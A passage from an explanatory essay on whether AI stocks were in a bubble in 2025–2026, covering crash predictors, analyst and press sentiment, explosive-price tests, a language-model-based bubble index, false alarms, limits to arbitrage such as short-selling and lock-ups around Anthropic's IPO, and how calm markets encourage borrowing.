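- acceleration, meaning that prices rose fastest near the end of the run-up

Acceleration distinguishes between industries with the same two-year return. If one industry doubles in two years by rising steadily at about 41 percent a year, and another hardly moves for 18 months and then doubles in the last six, the second is more dangerous by this measure.

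Some popular signs did not help predict crashes. Heavy trading was common both in booms that ended in a crash and in those that did not. An industry's sales growth, which might reassure investors, did not distinguish the two either, at least in the American data.

Rising volatility, share issuance, accelerating prices and outperformance by young companies also tended to predict poor returns. This is the most serious challenge to Fama, because it concerns what investors earned as well as how often prices fell. A risk premium can't easily explain the poor returns, since investors should demand a higher return from an industry that is becoming more volatile.

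Greenwood and colleagues found at least five characteristics that predicted returns across 40 cases, even after correcting for the number they tested. The correction matters because if 20 useless characteristics each have a 5 percent chance of passing a test, one will pass on average. High volatility and share issuance also predicted crashes in the international data. But researchers had already written about most of these signs after studying famous bubbles, so hindsight partly influenced the choice of what to test.

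### What analysts and journalists thought at the peak

Hardly anyone warns about most shares that boom and then crash. Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg studied this in *Bubble Beliefs*, a 2025 working paper that Powell (2026) describes in detail in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*. They collected 5,306 boom-bust episodes in single American shares over 43 years. Each share had doubled within a year, cost more than five times its sales or book value, and then lost at least half its value within 24 months.

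At the peak, analysts expected these shares to return 52 percent over the next year. They were optimistic about shares in general, expecting 35 percent from the average share, which is far more than shares usually earn. But they were most optimistic about the shares that were about to collapse, and only 7 percent of their forecasts were for a loss. They also expected the companies' earnings to grow by more than 30 percent a year over the long term, compared with less than 15 percent for the market.

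Investors who bet against shares did not predict the crashes either, or could not act on their predictions. Three months before the peak, short interest averaged about 5 percent of the shares, below the market average. It rose only after prices had begun to fall.

Journalists wrote more about the shares as prices rose, but fewer than 10 percent of the articles used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that proportion did not increase even after the crash began. Yahoo in 1999 was typical, but GameStop in 2021 was an exception, because the press called it a mania while it was happening.

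Powell concludes from this that a market full of bubble warnings is safer than one without them. That does not follow. Greenwood and Stolborg picked these episodes because the shares crashed, so the episodes can show how common warnings were before crashes, but not how common crashes were after warnings. An invented example with 1,000 booms shows the difference:

| | Booms | Crashes | Crash rate |
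|---|---|---|---|
| Much bubble talk | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Little bubble talk | 900 | 450 | 50% |

In this sample, 85 percent of the 530 crashes followed little bubble talk, because most booms attract little of it. Booms that people call bubbles are still more likely to crash than other booms, though someone who looked only at the crashes would conclude the opposite.

Greenwood and Stolborg avoided this problem in another test, in which they tried to predict which run-ups would end in a crash. When analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth were one standard deviation higher, the probability of a 50 percent crash rose from 67 to 75 percent. High fees for borrowing a share also predicted a crash. Short interest did not, although Martin and Shi found that it helped predict crashes for companies in the S&P 500. The results may differ because the boom-bust sample includes small companies,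 whose shares are often hard to borrow. Extreme optimism about a share is therefore a modest warning sign, but this doesn't mean that pessimism about AI shares in general makes them safe.

Commentators have confidently drawn opposite conclusions from internet searches. American searches for "AI bubble" rose by 950 percent in 2025, peaked in early November and had mostly faded by mid-January 2026. Powell saw the decline as a sign of growing danger. But Capital Spectator (2025) quotes The Economist's finding that a surge in searches predicts a fall in prices much better than high valuations do. The Economist's examples included bitcoin and GameStop, which are famous partly because they crashed. A peak in searches can also be identified only after searches have declined.

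Nvidia's shares did not clearly support either view. Someone who sold during the quiet January of 2026 would have missed a 29 percent gain to October's record, but would have avoided a loss by early December.

### Tests for explosive prices

Statisticians have tried to take opinion out of the matter by testing whether a price is growing in a way that ordinary prices do not. The starting point is an equation that relates today's price to yesterday's:

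xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, μ is a constant and uₜ is the day's unpredictable change. In practice, the equation also includes a few recent price changes. If δ is 1, the best guess for today's price is yesterday's plus a steady drift. If δ is greater than 1, the price is explosive: the higher it gets, the faster it tends to grow. A rational bubble should eventually become explosive because it has to keep growing faster than dividends.

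Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, date bubbles by estimating δ again each day from all the prices so far. They then calculate τ(δ̂ − 1), where τ is the number of days and δ̂ is the estimate, and take a value above about ln(τ) / 10 as a sign of explosive growth. With 500 days of prices and an estimate of 1.002, the statistic is 1.0, which is above the threshold of 0.62. If the statistic stays above the threshold for two months, they date the start of a bubble. They date its end when the statistic falls below a separate threshold and stays there for a month.

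An older version of the test is the usual benchmark for dating bubbles, according to *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (2025). That version assumes constant volatility, so it can misclassify a turbulent period as explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells designed their test to allow for changing volatility, and compared the two on 12 large technology and chip companies.

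For 2022 to 2026, the older test found explosive prices in 11 of the 12 stocks. The newer test found them in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron. The episodes in TSMC, Alphabet and Micron began in September and October 2025 and were continuing when the data ended in early 2026. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon showed no lasting episode. The newer test also found nothing in the Nasdaq index for 2020 to 2026, though it found the bubble of the 1990s.

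The evidence for most of the six companies is fairly weak. Sarkar and Wells set the threshold so that a price with no bubble would exceed it about one time in ten at any given date, so one false alarm among 12 companies would be unsurprising. Only Micron's 95 percent confidence interval for δ lay entirely above 1. They favour their test partly because they find it implausible that nearly every company had a bubble, but an implausible result can still be right. Their simulations are a better argument, because the new test found the start of 64 to 98 percent of simulated bubbles, depending on the bubble's timing, compared with 53 to 96 percent for the older test.

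Even a perfect test of this kind could not show that a price is too high, because it uses no information about profits. If investors learn quarter after quarter that a company will grow faster than they thought, its price can rise explosively and still be fair. An explosive episode can also end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but the shares were at about $147 that November and reached their record close in October 2026.

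The test can also signal a bubble far too early. It dates the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the peak. The index has never fallen back to its April 1995 level, even at the bottom of the crash in 2002, so an investor who sold at the signal never had a chance to buy back at a lower price.

### The 97 percent estimate

In late November 2026, news outlets reported that AI shares had a 97 percent chance of being in a bubble. London Business School had published *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), which advised leaders to prepare for a crash. The 97 percent figure comes from a paper by Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge. It is for September 2026, just before AI shares began to fall, but the researchers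 did not announce it until November.

Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that researchers used language models to read about 796,000 articles from The Economist, of which about 468,000 discussed financial markets in substance. The models scored each of those 468,000 articles on qualities such as how strongly it described speculation. The researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008, and combined the scores into an index.

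Financial journalists have consistently overestimated the risk of a crash. Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, quotes the Financial Times's summary that their articles implied an average probability of about 20 percent that the market would collapse within six months, and never less than 12 percent. The actual frequency was 5.7 percent, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). Journalists' warnings are therefore uninformative on their own, but Grotteria argues that it matters "whether they are warning louder than usual", and that in 2026 they were.

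The researchers turned the scores into a probability with three statistical models. The 97 percent comes from a dynamic factor model, which assumes that many noisy measures share one hidden cause and tries to estimate it. The other two models gave about 40 percent. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) relays a claim that even the lower figure is far above the historical average, which would make all three results unusually high. But the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the model. The odds of a bubble are 32 to 1 in favour at 97 percent and 2 to 3 at 40 percent, and the choice of model accounts for the whole difference.

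These figures estimate the probability that a bubble exists. As *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out, that is not the probability of a crash. A bubble can last for years. Suppose a bubble has a 30 percent chance of bursting in any year, or about 50 percent over two years. A 97 percent probability of a bubble then means a 29 percent chance of a burst within a year, and a 40 percent probability means a 12 percent chance. The size of the fall would still be unknown.

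CFi.CN reports that the index gave a signal in 74 percent of bubble periods. That is encouraging, but to judge how far to trust a signal, an investor also needs to know how often the index gave one when there was no bubble. If bubbles exist in one month out of ten and the index gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other months, 62 percent of its signals are correct. If it gives a false alarm in 15 percent of the other months, only 35 percent of its signals are correct.

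Using the index also reduced the error by 11 percent in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months. A typical error of 25 percentage points, for example, would still be about 22.

Techkoll gives 1843 to 2013 as the dates of the articles, so the estimate for 2026 also depends on how well the researchers extended the index past 2013. A list of known bubbles probably consists mostly of booms that burst, which makes a lasting boom harder for the models to identify. A language model trained on text about the dot-com crash may also recognise an article from 1999 and score it with hindsight, unless the researchers prevented this.

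### False alarms

Many warnings are followed by no crash, or by one so late that heeding them would have been expensive. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63 percent on average. The economy grew instead, and anyone who sold shares because of the forecast and stayed out of the market missed the S&P 500's 24 percent gain in 2023. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since an event with a probability of 63 percent fails to happen more than a third of the time.

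Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, is one of the best-known investors who warn of bubbles for years on end. He writes in *Valuing AI* (Grantham 2026) that GMO counts an asset as a bubble when its price, adjusted for inflation, is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. The firm studied more than 300 such cases and found only a few in which a lasting change had justified the price. By this measure, American shares had been in a bubble for a long time, and Grantham expected it to burst "sooner or later".

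A bubble warning can be right about where prices end up and still be of little use to an investor. According to *The Lonely Skepticism of a Bull-Market Skeptic* (2024), Grantham said in March 2023 that the S&P 500 could fall by half. The index was at about 4,000 when he spoke. It had risen by about half by the end of 2024, and it stood at 6,870 in early December 2025. A fall by half from there would have taken it to 3,435, only about 14 percent below its level when he gave the warning. An investor who sold in 2023 would therefore have avoided a much smaller loss than the size of the crash suggests.

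People who warn of a crash every year are also almost bound to be right eventually. If a crash has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, someone who predicts one every year for 20 years has an 88 percent chance of being right at least once. On average, they will be wrong in 18 of the 20 years. Even successful investors have trouble with timing. Ray Dalio and Peter Lynch, two celebrated fund managers, were already worried about American shares in 1995, according to The Economist's *How to spot a bubble bursting*.

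The warnings about AI were also early, but not by as much. In October 2025, 54 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey said that AI shares were in a bubble, almost a year before Nvidia's record close. Some prominent commentators grew more confident only late in the boom. CFi.CN reported on 27 November 2026 that Owen Lamont, a finance scholar who had not previously believed in an AI bubble, had raised his estimate of the probability of one to 70 percent. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), written after weeks of falling prices, the economist Paul Krugman was still less sure about AI than he had been about housing 20 years earlier. Someone who becomes more confident after prices fall may be right, but that added confidence doesn't count as a prediction of the fall.

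Ordinary investors overestimate the danger as well. William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller examined decades of surveys that asked American investors how likely a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 was within the next six months. The average answer was about 20%. Only two such crashes have occurred in the past century, so the historical rate is about 1% for any six-month period. People gave higher estimates after the market had fallen, and even after an earthquake near their homes.

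If investors priced shares on the belief that they had a one-in-five chance of losing 20 percent every six months, shares would be very cheap. The expected loss would be about 8 percent a year, roughly as large as the whole premium that American shares have earned over safe assets. Many people who name a high figure in a survey probably do not trade on it. The surveys still count against the view that investors generally ignore the risk of a crash. They are compatible with the analysts' optimism in *Bubble Beliefs*, because someone can worry about the whole market and still expect a favourite share to do very well.

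A correct warning may also matter less to an investor who can wait. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026, people who bought American technology shares in March 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, were ahead of the American market by the time of the yearbook. Over the past 29 years, technology shares had returned 14.1 percent a year, turning $1 into about $46, while the market had returned 10.0 percent a year, turning $1 into about $16.

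This compares technology shares with other American shares, which were also expensive in March 2000, so it does not prove that technology shares were fairly priced. It also applies only to people who held the whole sector throughout. Many dot-com companies disappeared, and the Nasdaq index took 15 years to get back to its peak. Investors who had borrowed to buy, or who needed the money in 2002, could not wait for the recovery.

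## Why do sceptical investors not bring prices down?

Investors who bet against an overpriced share can run out of money before the price falls. Sceptics may also do better by holding the share a little longer, or be unable to borrow it cheaply. Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage. They weaken the earlier argument that a known danger must be in the price, because that argument depends on sceptics having enough money to move the price and selling until the return is fair.

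### A correct bet that runs out of money

An investor can bet against a share by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Suppose a fund shorts a share at 100, and the price rises to 160 before falling to 48. The fund earns 52 if it can keep the position open through a loss of 60.

Suppose also that the fund has 100 of its clients' money behind each share it shorts, and that its broker requires capital worth at least 30 percent of the share's current price. Ignoring interest and fees, the fund's position looks like this:

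| Share price | Profit or loss | Fund's capital | Capital the broker requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 130 | −30 | 70 | 39 |
| 160 | −60 | 40 | 48 |
| 48 | +52 | 152 | 14.40 |

The fund breaks the broker's rule once the price passes about 154, so it has to start buying back shares near the top, which pushes the price higher. A short position also grows as it loses money. This one equalled the fund's capital at the start and would be four times its remaining capital at 160.

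Clients can end the bet even sooner. If they withdraw 25 when the price reaches 130, the fund is left with 45 and has to start buying back at about 135.

A manager who foresees this will make a smaller bet. With 108 of capital behind each share, the fund would just have survived a price of 160 and earned 48 percent. But the manager doesn't know the price will stop there. To survive a rise to 250, the fund would need 225 behind each share, which cuts the return to 23 percent. The fund would also short fewer than half as many shares, so it would do less to bring the price down.

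Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explained why clients leave at such moments. Clients usually don't understand a specialist's trades well enough to judge them, so they judge the specialist by results. A loss may mean that a good bet has become even better or that the manager is no good, and clients can't tell which. Withdrawing money can therefore be sensible for each client, even though it shrinks the fund just when its expected profit is highest.

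Their model deals with the mirror image of a bubble, an asset that frightened traders have made too cheap. The asset is certain to be worth 1 in the end. Specialists have 0.20 to invest, and by spending all of it they raise the price from 0.70 to 0.90. Then the fear gets worse, and without the specialists the price would be 0.60. If they still had 0.20 they could hold it at 0.80, but the fall has cost them money and clients. What they have left is

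F₂ = F₁ × [1 + a(p₂ / p₁ − 1)]

F₁ and F₂ are the specialists' funds before and after the fall, p₁ and p₂ are the asset's prices at those times, and *a* measures how strongly clients react to the loss. If *a* is 1, the funds shrink only by the loss. Shleifer and Vishny set *a* at 1.2, which leaves the specialists with 0.164 and the price at 0.764. The specialists then sell some of their holding, although the asset is cheaper than before and certain to recover.

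Without withdrawals (a = 1), the price would still be only 0.771, so most of the damage in this example comes from the loss. Withdrawals would matter more if clients were more nervous, and with a at 2 the price would be 0.72.

Funds could forbid withdrawals, and some hedge funds do so for one to three years. Shleifer and Vishny thought such terms were uncommon because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager. Lenders can also demand their money back, often before clients can.

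The two economists acknowledged that clients may react slowly and that investors with secure money can step in and stop the spiral. Clients also bring in new money when a fund starts winning, so the economists could not say whether clients who move their money in response to results make markets less efficient in general. In Hombert and Thesmar's model, from *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, funds arrange their financing before they trade, and some always secure money. Those funds should be able to wait out a loss.

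### Why sceptics may stay invested

Unlike the short seller in the example, some sceptical investors may not want the price to fall yet. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed that well-informed investors may prefer to keep holding an overpriced share, even when together they have enough money to burst the bubble.

In their model, the price starts to outgrow the share's fundamental value on a date nobody knows. Professional investors notice one after another, and none of them can tell how many noticed earlier. Less sophisticated traders keep buying until a large enough fraction of the professionals has sold, and then the price collapses. A professional who already knows about the bubble sells when

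h × β = g − r

Here h is the chance that the bubble bursts in the coming month, β is the fraction of the price that would disappear, and g − r is how much faster the price grows than a safe investment. The left side is the expected loss from staying another month, and the right side is the extra gain.

Suppose the price grows 3 percentage points a month faster than a safe investment, it takes 40 months for all the professionals to notice, and half of them must sell to burst the bubble. The last ingredient, λ, is the monthly chance that the price starts to outgrow the fundamental value, say 1 percent. The model then gives the size of the bubble when it bursts:

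β* = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

η is the 40 months and κ is the half that must sell. The answer is 54 percent of the price, and the sequence goes like this:

1. In month 0 the price passes the fundamental value. From then on, another 2.5 percent of the professionals notice each month.
2. Someone who has just noticed sees about a 4.3 percent chance of a collapse in the coming month. The expected loss is 2.4 percent of the price and the extra gain is 3 percent, so it pays to stay.
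3. The longer they have known, the likelier it is that many others know too. After about six months the chance of a collapse reaches 5.5 percent, the two sides of the equation balance, and they sell.
4. By month 20 half the professionals know, which would be enough to burst the bubble if they all sold at once. But those who noticed in the last six months are still waiting, so only about 35 percent of all the professionals have sold.
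5. In month 26 the sales finally add up to half. The price falls by 54 percent, and the other half of the professionals are still holding the share.

If investors knew the date of the collapse, each would try to sell before the others, and the bubble would end at once. In this model nobody knows when the others will sell, so the bubble can continue. If the professionals took 20 months to notice the bubble instead of 40, it would burst when it made up only 29 percent of the price.

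In the model, a minor event can also trigger a crash. In month 22, 55 percent of the professionals know about the bubble. If surprise news leads them all to sell on the same day, the bubble bursts that day. The news can have this effect even if it has nothing to do with the company's income, because everyone sees it at the same time. A sudden drop in the price can have the same effect.

If the same event came in month 15, when fewer than 38 percent of investors know about the bubble, the attack would fail. Everyone would learn that too few investors were ready to sell, and those who had sold would buy back. The bubble would then be less likely to burst for a while. Events that everyone foresees do not have this effect, because investors have already taken the date into account.

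But a crash after minor news does not prove that this mechanism caused it, because minor news can also sharply lower a fair price. In the earlier example of a share with uncertain growth, a small change in the odds lowered the fair price by 16 percent.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that investors can't see how many others have already sold. Real investors get hints about what others think, such as the Bank of America survey in which most fund managers saw an AI bubble almost a year before Nvidia's record close. If knowing that others saw a bubble were enough to burst it, it should have burst sooner. Perhaps the managers were not sure enough to act, or perhaps there was no bubble. Abreu and Brunnermeier also used the different times at which investors notice the bubble to represent differences of opinion in general. Managers who learn from a survey that most of their peers see a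 bubble still don't know when those peers will sell.

### When optimists set the price

Limits on short selling can also keep prices too high when investors disagree, as the economist Edward Miller argued in 1977. Suppose the example share will be worth 120 in a year, or 50 if there is a crash. Half of investors put the chance of a crash at 5 percent and value the share at 109.91. The other half put it at 35 percent and value the share at 90.09. Their average estimate, 20 percent, is correct, and if both groups trade freely with equal weight, the price will be about 100. But if the pessimists can't short the share, they can only avoid owning it. The optimists then set the price, which can be as high as 109.91 if they have enough money to hold all the shares.

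Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can exceed even the most optimistic valuation. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth 100. Next year, the first group will still value it at 100 regardless of the company's sales. The second will value it at 140 if sales are good and 60 if they are bad, and everyone considers these outcomes equally likely. An owner will therefore be able to sell the share next year for 140 if sales are good and 100 if they are bad. Ignoring interest, investors will pay 120 for it today, although nobody thinks the company's income justifies more than 100. In lecture slides, Brunnermeier calls this option to resell crucial to speculative bubbles.

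The extra 20 depends on the lack of short selling. If the two groups could trade freely and had equal influence on the price, it would be about 120 after good sales and 80 after bad ones, and today's price would be 100.

In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson applied Miller's argument to internet shares, which gained more than 1,000 percent from early 1998 to February 2000. They looked at how hard the shares were to borrow. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale as a deposit and earns interest on it, at a lower rate when many people want to borrow the same shares. In February 2000, short sellers of internet shares earned 4.3 percent interest on average, compared with 5.4 percent for other shares. On the tenth of internet shares that were hardest to borrow, they earned less than 0.9 percent.

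Option prices also suggested that internet shares were hard to sell short. An investor can copy a share by buying a call, selling a put and holding a safe asset. For 36 percent of option pairs on internet companies, the share cost more than the copy even after trading costs, compared with 24 percent for other companies. Short sellers would normally remove such a gap by selling the share and buying the copy.

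These costs look too small to explain the boom on their own. Losing 1 percent a year in interest, or even 5 percent, would hardly have deterred someone confident that internet shares would halve within two years. Short sellers had borrowed only 2.8 percent of the average internet company's shares. Ofek and Richardson point out that the interest rate understates the problem, because a short seller may not find many shares to borrow at that rate and the lender may demand them back. But many sceptics probably could have shorted the shares and chose not to.

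Their evidence from lock-ups is more persuasive. When a company floats on the stock market, its founders, staff and early backers usually agree not to sell their shares for some months. Ofek and Richardson treated this as the strictest limit on selling, since these people can't sell even the shares they own. When the lock-ups of 305 internet companies ended, the shares fell by 2 percent in two days relative to other internet shares. From ten days before the lock-ups ended to ten days after, they fell by almost 9 percent.

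Investors had known the dates for months, so in an efficient market prices should already have reflected them. The falls suggest that sceptics could not sell enough beforehand. After those dates, about four insiders at the average company sold shares each month, compared with fewer than one in the months before.

Ofek and Richardson also suggested that the end of lock-ups helped to burst the bubble, by freeing nearly $300 billion of internet shares for sale by the summer of 2000. This is harder to establish, because their index of internet shares lost 58 percent in March and April, before some of those lock-ups had ended, and many other things changed that spring.

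### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that many hedge funds owned a lot of technology shares. Limits on short selling cannot alone explain this, because sceptics who were merely unable to short the shares would have owned none. Brunnermeier and Nagel used the quarterly holdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report to the American regulator. In March 2000, these managers had 31 percent of their share portfolios in the Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales, which made up only 21 percent of the market. The reports left out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found no sign that the funds had offset these holdings with unreported bets against the sector.

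The managers also sold individual technology shares around the time their prices peaked. They held 0.54 percent of a typical technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40 percent by the end of the quarter in which it peaked, and they kept selling afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by 4.5 percentage points a quarter.

These funds seem to have ridden the bubble deliberately, as investors do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. But the evidence covers only 12 quarters, and luck may explain some of the gains. The managers may instead have thought the shares were fairly priced and sold when they saw bad news coming. The funds owned only about 0.3 percent of all American shares, so they could not have stopped the boom by themselves.

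Larger investors behaved similarly. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. Institutions then sold heavily as prices started to fall, while individuals bought faster. This suggests that professionals as well as amateurs supported the boom, and it fits a crash in which professionals all sell at about the same time.

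Julian Robertson's experience at Tiger Management shows how hard it was to stay out of the internet boom. He refused to buy internet shares and had sold almost all of Tiger's technology shares by the end of 1999. Tiger made clients give six months' notice of withdrawals instead of three, but one of its main funds still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of that year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that he was liquidating the fund.

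Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's largest fund, bet against internet shares too early in 1999. The firm then raised the technology share of its portfolio from under 20 percent to about 60 percent in one quarter, and clients brought in new money. Druckenmiller held the technology shares too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he explained when he resigned in April 2000.

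Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against subprime mortgages, closed his fund in 2025 after betting against Nvidia and the software company Palantir. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025) quotes him as writing that his "estimation of value" was "not in sync with the markets". Robertson's case fits Shleifer and Vishny's argument well, because clients took their money out while he was losing. Burry's stated reason was his own disagreement with the market, so his case is weaker evidence for their argument, though it does show that a sceptic can leave without being forced to.

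### Can sceptics bet against AI?

Shares in large listed AI companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are cheap to short, because index funds and pension funds own huge numbers of them and lend them out for a small fee. Sceptics can also buy put options, which limit the loss to the price of the option, but a put expires, so its buyer also has to be right about the timing.

Nobody could borrow shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to short them before it floated in November 2026. In a private funding round, only the investors who want to buy affect the price. If ten funds look at a laboratory and it needs money from only two, the eight that consider it too expensive stay out. Sceptics could have shorted a listed company with a stake in the laboratory, such as Amazon or Alphabet, but that would have been mostly a bet against shopping, advertising and cloud computing.

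The flotation gave Anthropic a public share price that sceptics could sell against. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83, and the price rose 17 percent by the end of the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares in total, so the offering included only about 5 percent of them.

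Most of the remaining shares could not yet be sold. The company's filing of 10 November listed the earliest dates for reselling restricted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that this supply could push the price down over the following year.

Until those dates pass, the people most likely to want to sell, such as staff with most of their wealth in the company, have no influence on the price. Short selling may be limited too. Ofek and Richardson found that short sellers had borrowed 1.5 percent of the average internet company's shares before its lock-up ended, compared with 3.4 percent for companies whose lock-ups had ended.

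Lock-ups can hold back a large supply of shares. The rocket company SpaceX floated in June 2026, and when the first of its lock-ups ended, the number of shares that the public could trade more than doubled, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

Although the offering was only a small fraction of Anthropic, it was worth about $81 billion, while the median internet company in Ofek and Richardson's data was worth just under $1 billion in total. Short sellers may therefore find Anthropic shares to borrow much more easily than they found shares in a typical dot-com company. If Anthropic's share price falls when lock-ups end, that will be evidence that short sellers could not short enough beforehand.

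Investors could short Anthropic's shares, but doing so was risky. MarketWatch reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on 20 November. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) reports that they were about 45 percent above the offer price by 4 December, which puts them at about $120. Anyone who shorted them at $88.30 had lost about 36 percent in two weeks.

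Someone who thinks AI shares are fairly priced can reply that sceptics were largely free to bet against them. Miller's argument hardly applies to Nvidia, because pessimists could borrow its shares at any time. Many sceptics don't need to borrow. A pension fund that already owns Nvidia can sell without risking a margin call, and investors with secure funding can wait years for a bet to pay off. If such investors kept their shares at the October record, they may have thought the price was fair.

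The reply is convincing about short-selling costs, at least for the largest companies. It is less convincing against the other two explanations. Robertson's clients left because he was losing to the market, and they would have left even if borrowing shares had been free. The investors in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model hold their shares because they expect to gain by waiting, so cheaper shorting would not change their minds.

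These two explanations describe how a wrong price can last, whether it is too high or too low, so they don't show that AI shares were too expensive. Shleifer and Vishny's example is an asset that stays too cheap because the specialists who would buy it have run out of money. The same could happen to AI shares after a crash.

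## Why might markets underprice a risk that builds over years?

Markets may underprice a slowly building risk because calm years and good news make investors too confident, and because many investors have little reason to look more than a year ahead. Calm also lets investors borrow more, which makes a later crash worse. Limits to arbitrage help explain how a wrong price can last, but not why investors would underprice the risk in the first place.

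The main evidence comes from lending booms. Over the past century, bank shares crashed more often after banks lent heavily, yet people who held the shares through those years earned less than usual. Some economists conclude that investors overlooked the danger. Others think investors saw it and priced it correctly, or were more willing than usual to take risks.

### How calm years and good news change beliefs

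Investors are often right to worry less about a crash after years without one. Suppose they think the yearly chance of a crash is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent, so their estimate is 6 percent. Ten years without a crash are more likely if the chance is 2 percent, so after such a period they would lower their estimate to 4.4 percent using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability. If a crash followed, they would raise it to 7.4 percent. They would underprice a crash only if they lowered their estimate more than the evidence justified, or if the calm itself made a crash more likely.

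In 2012 the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that investors ignore unlikely bad outcomes altogether, which economists call neglected risk. In *Is Risk Mispriced in a Credit Boom?*, Muir (2019) describes how this could lead to a crisis. People who think the world is safe borrow heavily and fail to see how fragile their borrowing has made the financial system. The analysts who gave a housing meltdown a 5 percent chance in 2005, and then didn't discuss it, came close to neglecting the risk in this way.

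A related theory, diagnostic expectations, gives the error a formula. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic bubbles*, start from a finding in psychology that people overrate whatever is distinctive about a group. Many people who hear that someone is Irish greatly overestimate the chance of red hair. Only about 10 percent of Irish people have it, but that is far more than elsewhere. In the same way, investors give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely, and too little to the rest:

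F = E₀ + (1 + θ)(E₁ − E₀)

Estimates based on analysts' earnings forecasts suggest that investors react to about three years of news roughly twice as strongly as they should. If the news over that period justifies raising a growth forecast by one percentage point, investors raise theirs by about two.

Suppose good news raises the justified forecast of an industry's earnings growth from 5 to 9 percent a year, while the standard deviation stays at 5 percentage points. Investors with a θ of 1 will expect 13 percent. If growth is normally distributed, the actual chance that earnings will shrink falls from 16 to 3.6 percent, but these investors put it at 0.5 percent. A growth forecast that is 4 points too high therefore leads them to underestimate the chance of a decline by a factor of almost eight.

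In the model, this kind of optimism lasts only while good news keeps coming, because investors overreact only to recent news. The price falls when the news stops getting better, even if there is no bad news.

Calm years alone have a weaker effect. If investors in the crash example overreact to the past three years in the same way, this lowers their estimate of crash risk after ten calm years from 4.4 to 4.0 percent, but raises it after the crash from 7.4 to 11.6 percent. Diagnostic expectations therefore explain excitement about a new technology, or panic after a crash, better than complacency that builds slowly.

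Investors may also expect prices that have risen to keep rising. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, cite surveys of home buyers and share investors, as well as laboratory experiments, in which people did this. In their model, some investors give about 90 percent of the weight to past price changes and 10 percent to whether the asset is good value. Once a run of good news has pushed the price high enough, investors who care only about value sell their entire holding. They can't sell short, so after that they have no influence on the price, much like the pessimists in Miller's argument.

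Muir's data suggest that lenders and borrowers expect past safety to continue more than they expect past gains to. In 17 advanced economies since 1870, lending grew faster after periods of low volatility in share prices and more slowly after a housing crash or a financial crisis. High past returns on shares and houses were not clearly followed by faster growth in lending. However, calm house prices and steady economic growth also showed no clear link with later lending. Muir does not claim that low volatility caused lending to grow faster.

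### How calm allows more borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky summed up the danger of quiet times as "stability is destabilizing". In 2014 Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov called a version of this the volatility paradox, in which low volatility can make a system-wide crisis more likely. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer explain in *Learning from History* (2018) that banks and funds use recent volatility to set their risk limits, so calm markets let them take bigger positions with the same capital.

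A common limit of this kind uses value at risk, the loss that a fund should exceed only rarely, such as in one month out of 100. If returns follow a bell curve around zero, that loss is 2.33 times the monthly volatility times the size of the position. The largest permitted position is therefore

position = limit / (2.33 × volatility)

Suppose a fund has capital of 100 and sets the limit at 10 percent of it. When monthly volatility is 4 percent, the fund can hold shares worth up to 10 / (2.33 × 0.04), or 107. If measured volatility halves to 2 percent, it can hold up to 215. The table shows what happens if prices then fall by 20 percent and measured volatility returns to 4 percent.

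| | Volatility was 4% | Volatility had halved to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the fall | 107 | 215 |
| Amount borrowed | 7 | 115 |
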